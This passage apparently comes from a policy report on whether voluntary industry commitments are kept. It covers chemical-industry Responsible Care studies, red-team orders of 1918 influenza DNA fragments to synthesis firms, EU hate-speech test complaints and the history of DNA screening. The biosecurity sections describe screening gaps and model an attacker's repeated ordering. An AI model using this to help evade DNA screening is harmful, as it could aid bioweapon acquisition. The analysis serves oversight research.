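Pooled studies combine schemes that differ in almost every respect. The effect of a commitment is easier to identify within a single industry where some firms made it and others didn't, with reliable data on both groups from before and after. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme comes closest to meeting these conditions.

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

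*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have programmes for reducing waste but let each firm decide by how much. A company could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning its factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

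Researchers could measure Responsible Care's effect because a separate law requires both members and non-members to report pollution. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. Most chemical firms never joined Responsible Care, so they provide a comparison group. In other concentrated industries, almost every company tends to join a scheme at about the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

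The reports come from the factories themselves, so they contain errors. They also cover routine pollution much better than accident risk, even though an accident led to the programme.

### Members improved no faster than non-members

King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

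King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted every plant's emissions from its size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This kept them from calling a firm careless simply because it had large plants or made a product that is hard to make cleanly.

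By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began. They also tended to be larger, better known, more dependent on chemicals, and active in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox take this as evidence that a scheme without penalties attracts poor performers.

The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it looks, however. Most of the 1990 members already belonged to the trade association and had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in it. They may have joined the association years earlier for its lobbying, so their pollution is weak evidence of which firms the pledge attracted. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations, as would be expected if poor performers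 were ruining the program's reputation.

To see whether membership changed conduct, King and Lenox estimated an equation of this form:

Improvement = β′x + δ(member) + ε

Improvement is the yearly fall in a firm's emissions relative to its branch of the industry. The x stands for other factors that might affect improvement, including the firm's size and how polluting it was at the start, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient δ is the difference in improvement associated with membership, and it should be positive if the programme worked.

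The estimate for firms was −0.045, so members were improving more slowly than comparable non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a tenth of the typical variation between firms. King and Lenox then compared each firm only with itself at other times, which removes any permanent difference between firms. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant. Only the few firms that joined or left could contribute to this test, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

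The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during these years, but almost all of the acceleration after 1989 was among non-members. Their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by about 2. A trade association could therefore have misleadingly cited the industry-wide fall as a success for its programme.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most among firms that had not joined, perhaps by making campaigners and regulators look harder at them. The same problem arose with the Charlotte house builders, where a benefit that spread to everybody would have made the measure look useless. If that happened here, comparing members with non-members understates what Responsible Care achieved. But other pressures could explain why non-members improved. The compulsory reports informed the public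 about every plant, and in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

King and Lenox tested three ways a scheme might work without penalties. Members might shame one another, absorb shared values, or learn better methods at the association's many meetings. Any of these should have made members improve faster than non-members, but members did not. The study is therefore evidence against relying on mild peer pressure, professional norms and imitation in a large industry where firms assess their own compliance. It does not show that these mechanisms are always weak, and King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's programme, which had fewer members and a regulator able to punish them.

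### Correcting for who joined

Because firms choose whether to join, the results could be biased in either direction. Some may join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help or cover, and others because they were going to clean up anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of their 2013 study. Using data from 1988 to 2001 on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms, they measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. They also criticised King and Lenox's figures on plant size, which relied partly on factories' own reports of yearly changes in output. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

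Between 1990 and 2000, pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at plants owned by the programme's members and by 2.6 percent a year at other plants. This raw comparison is weak evidence of the effect of joining, because members' plants were larger, dirtier and in different branches of the industry.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, which here are factors that would push a firm to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose the chemical company Dow faces strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure may persuade Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member's plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If the programme works, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall. Researchers can focus on membership that arises this way to partly separate the programme's effect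 from the reasons for joining.

In a simple comparison that allowed for differences such as size and past pollution, members' plants polluted about 20 percent more per employee than other plants. Much of this apparent harm from membership came from the kind of firm that joined. Correcting for who joined shrank the gap to between 3 and 5 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Plausible effects in the draft ranged from a 2 percent reduction in pollution to a 12 percent increase, so a large benefit is unlikely. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants polluted 7 to 9 percent more than they would have outside the programme. The final study's estimate of the average increase was 15.9 percent.

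The method works only if pressure on one plant has no other effect on its sister plants. That is doubtful, because a company that develops a cleaner process in New Jersey may well use it in Louisiana. Another instrument was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, but these early members may have differed from other firms in ways that also affected their pollution. The instruments passed the usual statistical checks, but these can miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

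Both versions of the paper failed to find a reduction, as did King and Lenox. That result is more reliable than the estimated increase, because the estimate changed so much between versions. An increase would fit the moral hazard theory, in which firms relax once membership protects them from criticism. In the draft, cleaner plants were more likely to get worse after joining, while the programme may have led some of the dirtiest plants to improve. But it clearly reduced pollution at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

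### Share prices after an accident

Barnett and King's theory of shared reputation may explain why members kept paying for the programme even if they didn't pollute less. Barnett and King tested the theory by looking at what investors did after accidents.

Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they compared the five-day change in the share prices of other firms with chemical operations with the change expected from movements in the wider stock market. Their sample contained 735 firms. A fall in a competitor's shares suggests that investors expected the accident to cost that company money too, for example through new regulation or lost sales.

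Before Bhopal, an accident at one firm lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss to other firms was about 1.1 percent, nearly as much as the roughly 1.4 percent lost by the firm that had the accident, averaged over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

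One weakness of a comparison over time is that people may have been forgetting Bhopal. Barnett and King tested for this by adding the time since the disaster to their equations, and it explained nothing further. But other things changed around the same time. The government began publishing factories' toxic releases in the late 1980s, so investors may have learned less from an accident.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing accidents at members with accidents at other firms. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered share prices in the rest of the industry by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards, it lowered them by about 0.3 points less than an accident at a non-member. It is not obvious why fading memories or government data would have changed the market's reaction to members' accidents in particular.

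Even so, the estimates are less certain than 30,751 observations would suggest, because the observations all come from the same 92 accidents, and only about 4 percent of them date from before Bhopal.

Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the damage that members' accidents did to the whole industry, including firms that had never joined. This supports shared reputation as a reason to create a scheme. They also found that members' shares held up no better than non-members' when another firm had an accident, which counts against the idea that investors saw membership as a sign of a safer firm.

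It also doesn't explain why most members stayed when firms outside the programme got the same protection for free. Theories of free-riding predict that members would leave. Some researchers think that large chemical companies pressed their suppliers to take part, since the industry is its own largest customer. Barnett and King point out that the evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

### Protecting a reputation without polluting less

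The findings on pollution and share prices are compatible because much of what Responsible Care required was communication. Its first code required managers to find out what worried people living near their plants and to explain the risks. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. It also improved an emergency centre that connected firefighters with experts on the chemicals they were facing.

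After touring an Exxon plant and learning about its safety precautions and its monitoring of air and water, a city manager told a trade magazine, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." He still didn't expect the industry to be safe all the time. Someone who knows that accidents happen, and knows the people running the plant, has less reason to conclude from one explosion that the whole industry is out of control, even if the plant releases as much pollution as before.

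Barnett and King didn't measure how much members communicated, so this explanation fits the results but isn't proven. Lobbying could also have reassured investors by making new laws less likely. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Givel, who read the trade association's confidential documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

Better communication can help residents respond faster in an emergency because they know what a plant handles, and they may be right to worry less if they had overestimated the danger. But it can also weaken the pressure on companies to be careful. In the late 1980s, a chemical company lost money when its competitors had accidents, so it had good reason to care how safely they ran their plants. Once those losses disappeared, it had less reason to monitor them.

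### Outside certification

Critics had long complained that members assessed themselves, and the association eventually responded by requiring outside checks. When the Duke Chronicle reported on Lenox's findings in October 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members needed an outside body to certify that they met Responsible Care's requirements. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* says that companies must have third-party audits.

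If voluntary schemes fail for lack of inspection, this change should have helped. King and Lenox had suggested in 2000 that a scheme might need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. Two later studies tested the effect of certification by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005. This comparison should remove the influence of any recession or new law that affected both groups.

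Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, using instrumental variables to account for firms choosing whether to join. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect of certification.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents, which were closer to the programme's original concern. Using data on 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms over the same years, they also found no significant effect.

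Neither result rules out a modest benefit. Serious accidents are rare, so even a thousand plants may not have enough to reveal a small improvement. The association was already changing the programme by 2002, and members that prepared early would have made some of their improvements before 2005. Those improvements would then be part of the studies' baseline.

Still, two null results are a reason not to assume that audits will fix a weak commitment. An auditor can only check what the scheme requires. The original codes required management procedures but set no limit on pollution, so a plant could have followed them perfectly without becoming cleaner. If the revised requirements also covered only procedures, certification would mainly have confirmed that those procedures existed. Potoski and Prakash did find a benefit from ISO 14001, which is also a management standard, but they measured compliance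 with government regulations, where the law already specified what a plant had to achieve.

By the time certification was introduced, Responsible Care also required little that the law didn't. In May 2006 the trade publication Quality Digest, explaining why the association had overhauled the programme, reported that 87 percent of its requirements went beyond American regulations in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002. Audits could therefore add little on most points, because the law already required members to comply.

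The same figures could be evidence that voluntary practice informed later law. Chemical companies may have shown that certain practices were affordable, making it easier for regulators to require them of every company. If so, comparing members with non-members after the law changed would miss the programme's main achievement. But regulators were also responding to Bhopal, and might have written the same rules without the industry's help. To find out, a researcher would have to trace individual requirements from the codes into the regulations and check whether officials had relied on the companies' experience.

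## Test orders and test complaints that checked what companies did

A company that reports on its own safety checks can count the problems it caught but not the ones it missed. If a DNA-synthesis firm stopped 40 suspicious orders last year, it may have received 50 or 400. Testers who pose as customers know which of their orders a careful firm would stop, so they can count the misses too. Staff may also be more careful when an auditor arrives by appointment, but they have no reason to behave differently when they cannot tell a test from ordinary business.

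Journalists and scientists have placed test orders with DNA companies, and campaign groups have sent test complaints to social media companies. They did this to check whether the companies act on their promises.

### Orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus

In June 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and had a short piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, after asking scientists how to make the order as harmless as possible. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) think DNA companies probably took the story as a warning that misuse of one firm's products would embarrass all of them. Several formed a consortium that summer. But a single order could not show how many companies would have made the same mistake.

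Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much larger test in October 2023. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. Kevin Esvelt, who led the team, told a US Senate committee that 36 of the companies shipped the fragments. Esvelt (2024) writes in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the customer gave a false name, had no connection with influenza research and pretended to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* quotes the team's conclusion that nearly all screening practices in use that month had failed.

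Companies described their screening much more favourably at the time. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 DNA companies and related organisations between September and November 2023, 14 of them members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Most described a "zero-trust" approach to both sequences and customers. Only seven evaluated their own procedures, and some of the others said that automation made this unnecessary. Only 18 of the 56 organisations approached took part, and they were probably more confident in their screening than the rest. The interviews and the test orders may also have involved different firms, but anyone relying on the interviews alone would have expected far fewer than 36 shipments.

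### The dispute over the test

The consortium replied that the study was misleading. Esvelt's testimony partly supports the companies, because everything they did was legal. American law did not regulate DNA synthesis, and federal controls on the 1918 virus did not stop anyone buying its DNA in pieces. The consortium had asked Congress for regulation. Esvelt said its members don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

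A shipment could therefore have at least three explanations. The firm may not screen at all, it may screen badly, or it may have followed a standard that did not cover the order. The count of 36 cannot separate them, but a test that used several kinds of order could:

| Explanation | Order that the standard clearly covers | Order that the standard doesn't cover | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
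| The firm doesn't screen | Shipped | Shipped | Require screening |
| The firm screens badly | Sometimes shipped | Usually shipped | Test and audit firms |
| The firm follows a standard with a gap | Investigated | Shipped | Rewrite the standard |

A lack of screening probably explains only some of the shipments. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, cites experts' estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. If a fifth of the 38 firms did no screening, that would explain about eight of the 36 shipments. The true share of firms may be higher, because the estimate is a share of orders and small firms may be less likely to screen. But Epstein and colleagues report that twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium, whose members agree to screen. Only two firms refused, so at least ten members shipped.

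Poor screening is plausible because nobody regularly checked the members. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research body, reports that a firm had to show it could screen orders before it joined, but that as of 2022 the scheme did not test members again. This left the scheme open to the moral hazard that Lenox warned about, in which members relax after joining.

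The software itself seems to detect dangerous sequences well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones. However, the developers knew they were taking a test. NIST also built the test from existing recommendations, so it could not reveal gaps in them. The test did not cover what a company's staff do after the software flags a sequence.

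A gap in the standard could explain why companies did not recognise the sequences, but it explains less well why they accepted the customer. As EBRC describes it, the American guidance of the time also recommended that companies verify customers' identity and legitimacy. A buyer with a false name and a false employer should have failed that check. Companies may check customers less closely when the software does not flag an order. If so, a gap in the list of sequences would weaken both checks.

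It is also hard to say that a firm screens badly, because there is no agreed definition of a dangerous sequence. The tools in the NIST test disagreed partly because their developers used different definitions. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* links gaps in the existing guidelines and standards to uneven screening. So vague wording probably caused some of the failures, even at firms that meant to keep their promise.

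### Later tests of DNA companies

In 2024 and 2025 EBRC planned and ran a broader test, which varied the customers and the sequences. EBRC consulted DNA companies, law enforcement and security agencies about the design, according to its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. This answers part of the objection to the MIT test, because companies could say beforehand what would be a fair test. Varying the orders should also help separate the three explanations.

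EBRC intended to brief officials and companies with an anonymised report, and the results remain unpublished. The main public account of them is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It was written by people who worked on EBRC's test and reviewed two other unpublished tests from 2023 and 2024. The paper concludes that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer. It also reports that some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough, so a firm's own statement that it screens is poor evidence that it screens properly.

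These later tests make it less likely that the MIT result was merely a product of that team's method. But outsiders cannot check the figures, and the people describing them have a stake in the matter because they work at Sentinel Bio, which paid for EBRC's test, funds screening projects and wants governments to make screening compulsory. A published list of failures would help criminals choose a supplier, which is a good reason for secrecy. But secrecy also prevents customers from punishing the firms that failed, so the tests can do little to make poor screening harm a firm's reputation.

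### How many companies have to screen

If a few companies refuse dangerous orders, the buyer can try others. The writers of the IFP essay worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, to model how much protection partial screening provides. Their model is a Markov chain, which means that it follows a would-be attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability:

1. The attacker may give up, or the police may intervene, before any order.
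2. The attacker gets the DNA by identifying a company that doesn't screen, by choosing one at random, or by choosing a company whose screening fails.
3. A company that catches the order may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who has failed, but whom nobody has arrested or discouraged, can try again.

They found that screening barely reduces the risk when few companies do it, and that going from 10 to 20 percent of companies hardly helps. Once 50 to 60 percent screen, further increases reduce the risk much more. They recommend a target of 80 percent, though they say this is not a sharp threshold.

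A simplified version shows how repeated attempts produce this pattern. Let q be the share of companies that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and s the chance that a refused attacker gives up or is arrested. If the attacker chooses companies at random, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

P = (1 − qe) / (1 − qe(1 − s))

The numerator is the chance of succeeding on any one attempt, and the denominator allows for further attempts after a refusal. With e = 0.9 and s = 0.3, which are numbers chosen only for illustration, the results are:

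| Companies that screen | Attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 27% |

Going from 10 to 20 percent lowers the attacker's chances by 3 points, while going from 80 to 100 percent lowers them by 29. In this version the curve steepens gradually, with no turning point at 50 or 60 percent. The IFP essay's model also varies how often attackers are deterred or arrested, so where its turning point falls may depend on those assumptions. The essay's appendix lists the steps but not the probabilities, and the writers offer the model on request.

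The most important assumption is that attackers cannot tell which companies screen. If they can, they can order from one that doesn't, and P is 100 percent until every company screens. The essay defends the assumption with the example of LoJack, a radio transmitter that owners hid in their cars so that police could trace them. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. But the comparison is weak, because a professional thief steals many cars, while a person who wants a dangerous sequence may need to succeed only once. If 2 percent of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 100 cars has about an 87 percent chance of taking at least one that does.

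The essay therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, because attackers could use them to see which companies to avoid. But two of the mechanisms that might make companies keep their promises, reputational damage and buyer pressure, work only if customers know who screens. A place on a public list was also part of what the imaginary Firm A gained from its pledge. Customers could ask suppliers privately, but a company that doesn't screen might lie.

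The 80 percent target counts companies, whereas AEI's figure of 20 percent unscreened counts orders, so the figure does not show that the industry has reached the target. If a few large firms handle most orders, 80 percent of orders could be screened while most companies screen none, and an attacker can choose among about 200 companies worldwide. The essay concludes that voluntary adoption will not reach the target, because screening costs a company money while the benefits go mainly to other people. The conclusion depends on this free-riding argument as well as on the model, because the model does not predict how many companies will volunteer.

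### Test complaints about hate speech

The European Commission has published much more about its tests of social media companies. Under the 2016 hate-speech code, companies committed to review most complaints within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. From the end of 2016, the Commission organised a test roughly once a year, each lasting about six weeks.

*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how groups that campaign against racism and other discrimination tested how companies handled complaints. The groups first posed as ordinary users and reported posts they considered illegal. If a company ignored a report, they sent it again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations the company recognises as experts. They recorded the responses and passed them to the Commission.

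Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh, which ran from 28 March to 13 May 2022. In that round, 33 campaign groups and three public bodies sent 3,634 complaints from 21 countries. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) gives the percentage of reported posts that each company removed, by the date when the Commission published each round:

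| Company | Dec 2016 | May 2017 | Jan 2018 | Feb 2019 | Jun 2020 | Oct 2021 | Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 28.3 | 66.5 | 79.8 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 70.2 | 69.1 |
| YouTube | 48.5 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 58.8 | 90.4 |
| Twitter | 19.1 | 37.4 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 35.9 | 49.8 | 45.4 |
| Instagram | – | – | – | 70.6 | 42.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| TikTok | – | – | – | – | – | 80.1 | 60.2 |

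Across all companies, the removal rate fell from 71 percent in the 2020 results to 62.5 percent in 2021, then rose to 63.6 percent in 2022. The share of complaints reviewed within 24 hours fell much further, from 90.4 percent in 2020 to 81 percent in 2021 and 64.4 percent in 2022.

Even so, every company kept its promise on speed in 2022, because the code required them to complete only a majority of reviews within 24 hours. Twitter, the slowest, completed 54.3 percent in that time. One weakness of setting a target that signatories already exceed is that a company could become much slower without breaking the code.

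Removal rates are harder to interpret because people can disagree about whether a post should be removed. Facebook disagreed with the organisations on 15.5 percent of the posts they had reported, and YouTube disagreed on 3 percent. Companies removed 69.6 percent of posts calling for murder or violence against a group and 59.1 percent of posts that used abusive words or pictures. The posts left up probably included some that companies should have removed and some that lawyers would argue about.

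### Why the results rose and then fell

Publicity is a plausible reason for the early improvement. The Commission named each company in its results, and Facebook more than doubled its removals between the first two rounds. But companies were also learning how to handle complaints, and the code brought them into closer contact with the organisations that complained. The Commission kept naming companies when their results later got worse, so publicity cannot explain that decline unless companies had stopped caring about it.

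The prospect of a law could explain both changes. According to a Commission briefing reproduced by the news site EUbusiness, the test results fed into the Commission's work on regulating platforms, so companies had reason to show that voluntary measures worked. The resulting Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022, but by that spring companies could no longer expect to prevent it. If they had been trying to forestall regulation, their effort should then have fallen. But the companies' results did not all change in the same direction. TikTok increased its share of reviews within 24 hours from 82.5 to 91.7 percent, and YouTube removed far more posts than the year before, although both faced the same law.

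The best-known staff cuts, which are often blamed for weaker moderation, came too late to explain the 2022 results, because that test ended in May. Elon Musk bought Twitter and began dismissing staff in late October 2022, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced 11,000 redundancies that November. The pandemic fits the dates better, because the tests behind the 2020 results took place in late 2019, before it began. Campaign groups that ran their own tests in 2020 thought that problems such as disinformation about the virus were distracting the platforms from hate speech.

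Some of the change may have come from the mix of complaints. The Commission warns that its samples are not statistically representative, and the average depends on which companies receive the most complaints. In 2022, 30 percent of complaints went to Twitter, which removed a smaller share of posts than the other large platforms. A different mix could easily move the overall removal rate by a few percentage points. The mix explains the fall in speed less well, since every company except TikTok was slower in 2022 than in 2021.

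### Tests that companies knew about

Unlike with the MIT orders, companies knew roughly when to expect the official tests. The Commission announced a broad period but not exact dates. Campaigners told Michalon that companies could also recognise a test from the unusual pattern of complaints. One said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during a test. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew but doubted that this affected how they handled complaints.

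The campaign groups also ran their own tests outside the official rounds. The sCAN project compared data its groups collected during official rounds in 2018 and 2019 with data from their own rounds in 2019 and 2020. With few exceptions, companies removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. Another coalition tested the companies in 2021 and found that they mostly did worse than in the official exercise. From 2023, the SafeNet project monitored five platforms continuously and collected between about 1,700 and 7,200 cases on each. Most companies fell well short of the code.

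This is fairly direct evidence that companies take less care when they believe nobody is watching, as we would expect if fear of exposure motivates them. The campaigners had an interest in finding failures, and they sometimes reported different posts from different countries. In one of their tests, platforms assessed 98 percent of complaints in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2 percent in Romania, so the choice of countries could greatly affect the results. Staff cuts might also explain SafeNet's results, but not the results from 2019 to 2021.

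Announcing the test periods in advance probably made all the official results look too good. It doesn't explain the fall between 2020 and 2022, because companies had similar warning each time.

In 2022 companies removed a larger share of posts reported by trusted flaggers than of posts reported by apparent ordinary users. The gap was 25.4 percentage points, up from 13.5 the year before. Organisations often used the trusted-flagger channel for posts that a company had left online after a first complaint, which should have made removal less likely. The gap therefore suggests that companies respond partly to who is complaining.

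### The 2025 round

The Commission held no official round in 2023 or 2024 while it and the companies revised the code to fit the Digital Services Act. The next round ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 complaints. Companies reviewed 57.7 percent of the complaints within 24 hours and removed 60.6 percent of the posts.

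Both figures are lower than in 2022, and Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026) describes a slight decline in removals. But the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that its method changed too much for such comparisons. Every tested platform except X (formerly Twitter) also considered many of the complaints disputed or mistaken, often because organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. Only 241 of the 362 complaints TikTok received counted as valid.

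The Commission concluded that companies had kept their commitment to review at least half of complaints within 24 hours. When the revised code appeared in January 2025, EUbusiness reported that companies would make their best efforts to review at least two-thirds. The 2025 result met the lower target but not the higher one. A company can miss a best-efforts target without breaking its promise, so only the lower target is a firm commitment.

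Even the measured speed of review depends on who measures it. INACH, the network of campaign groups that coordinated the test, published partial data on more than 2,000 cases in its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026). In these data, TikTok reviewed 76.9 percent of complaints within 24 hours, compared with about 90 percent of valid cases in the official figures. YouTube's share was only 19.9 percent, but INACH judged whether a complaint had been reviewed by whether the company replied. YouTube seldom does, so it may have reviewed many complaints without telling anyone.

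A company can also assess complaints quickly without removing much content. The Slovak group digiQ, which monitored platforms separately during 2025, found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess a complaint but left nearly 80 percent of the reported content online. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal posts reported through the channel for ordinary users. But INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* records that platforms removed more than 85 percent of illegal content when expert organisations used their special channels.

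## Case histories from biotechnology

Test orders show what companies do but seldom why they do it. A case history can help explain why, because each mechanism should produce a different sequence of events and statements. Suppose a DNA company proposes a weak screening standard and drops it a month later. If buyers forced the change, they must have objected before the company dropped the standard, and its managers must have known. An evaluator can reject that explanation if buyers complained only afterwards. An earlier complaint would not prove that buyers forced the change, because competitors or officials may have complained in the same week.

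Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, and DNA synthesis companies began screening orders about 30 years later. In both cases people in the field acted first, and American research funders later made some of these measures conditions for grants.

### The pause on recombinant DNA experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape, and Berg postponed the experiment.

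In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, so they were asking themselves to stop as well. The signatories could not punish anyone who ignored the request, but there is no known breach of the pause.

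About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and to keep avoiding the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976 and required its grant-holders to follow them. As Epstein and colleagues describe, the guidelines call for research institutions to set up biosafety committees to oversee the work.

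Professional norms best explain how the pause began. Pollack's call came three years before the letter and five years before the guidelines, when no agency had proposed a rule. But norms alone don't explain why other scientists complied, including some who thought the danger exaggerated. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and they relied on one another for materials. Cohen attached conditions when he sent out the plasmid (a small loop of DNA) that carried new genes into bacteria. A scientist who broke the pause could not have published the results without revealing the breach, and the field was small enough for colleagues to notice one without formal inspection.

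NIH probably had some influence even before it had rules. The 1974 letter asked the NIH director to set up a committee to write guidelines, so scientists who depended on NIH grants could guess that they would soon need that committee's approval. The agency's influence mattered more as competition increased. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other laboratories to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results and started again with an approved one. A seven-month pause had done most laboratories little harm, but by 1977 a delay of a few weeks could decide who published first. A purely voluntary promise would probably have been harder to keep by then.

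The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend them to everyone but passed none. Many companies said they followed the guidelines anyway, and NIH later offered to review plans that companies submitted voluntarily. Outsiders could hardly check whether companies complied, because companies can keep experiments secret more easily than university scientists who want to publish. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory there.

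The pause took place in a small field whose members needed one another's materials and one agency's money. Scientists held off for some months, probably out of a sense of responsibility, strengthened by the expectation that colleagues would notice a breach. The strongest rival explanation is fear of outside control. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be sued if anybody fell ill, and many biologists later lobbied against the bills in Congress. That fear may well have helped produce agreement at the meeting, but it doesn't easily explain Berg's decision in 1971.

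### The 2009 contest over screening DNA orders

DNA companies had a more specific reason to worry about legislation. A 2004 US law set a minimum of 25 years in prison for making the smallpox virus without permission. According to Epstein and colleagues, the law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices. Seven of them formed the 2006 consortium partly to lobby for better rules, which they wanted in place before anyone misused synthetic DNA. The consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

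In April 2007 five German firms formed another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), and began drafting a code. It required a human expert to assess any order that resembled DNA from a dangerous organism. If the expert confirmed the risk, the company could fill the order only for a legitimate customer with a harmless purpose.

In mid-2009, the two largest gene makers, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed replacing expert review with software that would screen orders automatically against a list of dangerous sequences. This would have been quicker and cheaper, but Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 history of the dispute, reports that other companies resisted it because it would catch less than their existing methods. By September 2009, its supporters had backed down.

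The IASB finished its code on 3 November. GeneArt and another large firm, Blue Heron, declined to sign because the code left technical decisions to a group of experts who were not accountable to the companies. On 19 November they joined DNA2.0 and two others in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own protocol. The US government published draft guidance eight days later.

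| | What software compares an order with | Who assesses a match |
|---|---|---|
| DNA2.0 and GeneArt proposal | A preselected list of dangerous sequences | Nobody, since the software decides |
| IASB code | GenBank, a public database of known DNA sequences | A human expert |
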